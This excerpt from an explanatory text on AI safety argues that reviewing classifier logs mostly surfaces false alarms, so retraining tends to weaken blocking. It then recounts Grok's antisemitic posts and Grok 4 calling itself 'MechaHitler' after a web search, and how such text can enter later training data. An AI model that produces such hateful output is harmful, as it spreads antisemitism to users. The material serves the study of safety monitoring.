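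False alarms are much easier to find in logs than harmful requests that the classifier missed. In the earlier example of a million requests, reviewers could read a few hundred of the 10,940 blocked requests and discover that most were harmless. The 50 missed harmful requests are scattered among 989,060 allowed ones, so a random sample of 1,000 allowed requests would have about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one. If the operator retrains the classifier on what reviewers find, it will mostly learn to block less, because nearly all the errors they see are false alarms.

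A model's outputs can also influence later outputs through the web. About a week after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, searched the internet when someone asked for its surname, because it didn't have one. The search turned up a viral joke about the earlier incident, and the model gave its name as "MechaHitler". xAI said it dealt with this by changing the prompts (quoted in Willison, 2025). The posts and the jokes about them are still on the public web, where pretraining crawlers can copy them. If they get through the filters, changing a prompt will not remove what a later model learns from them.
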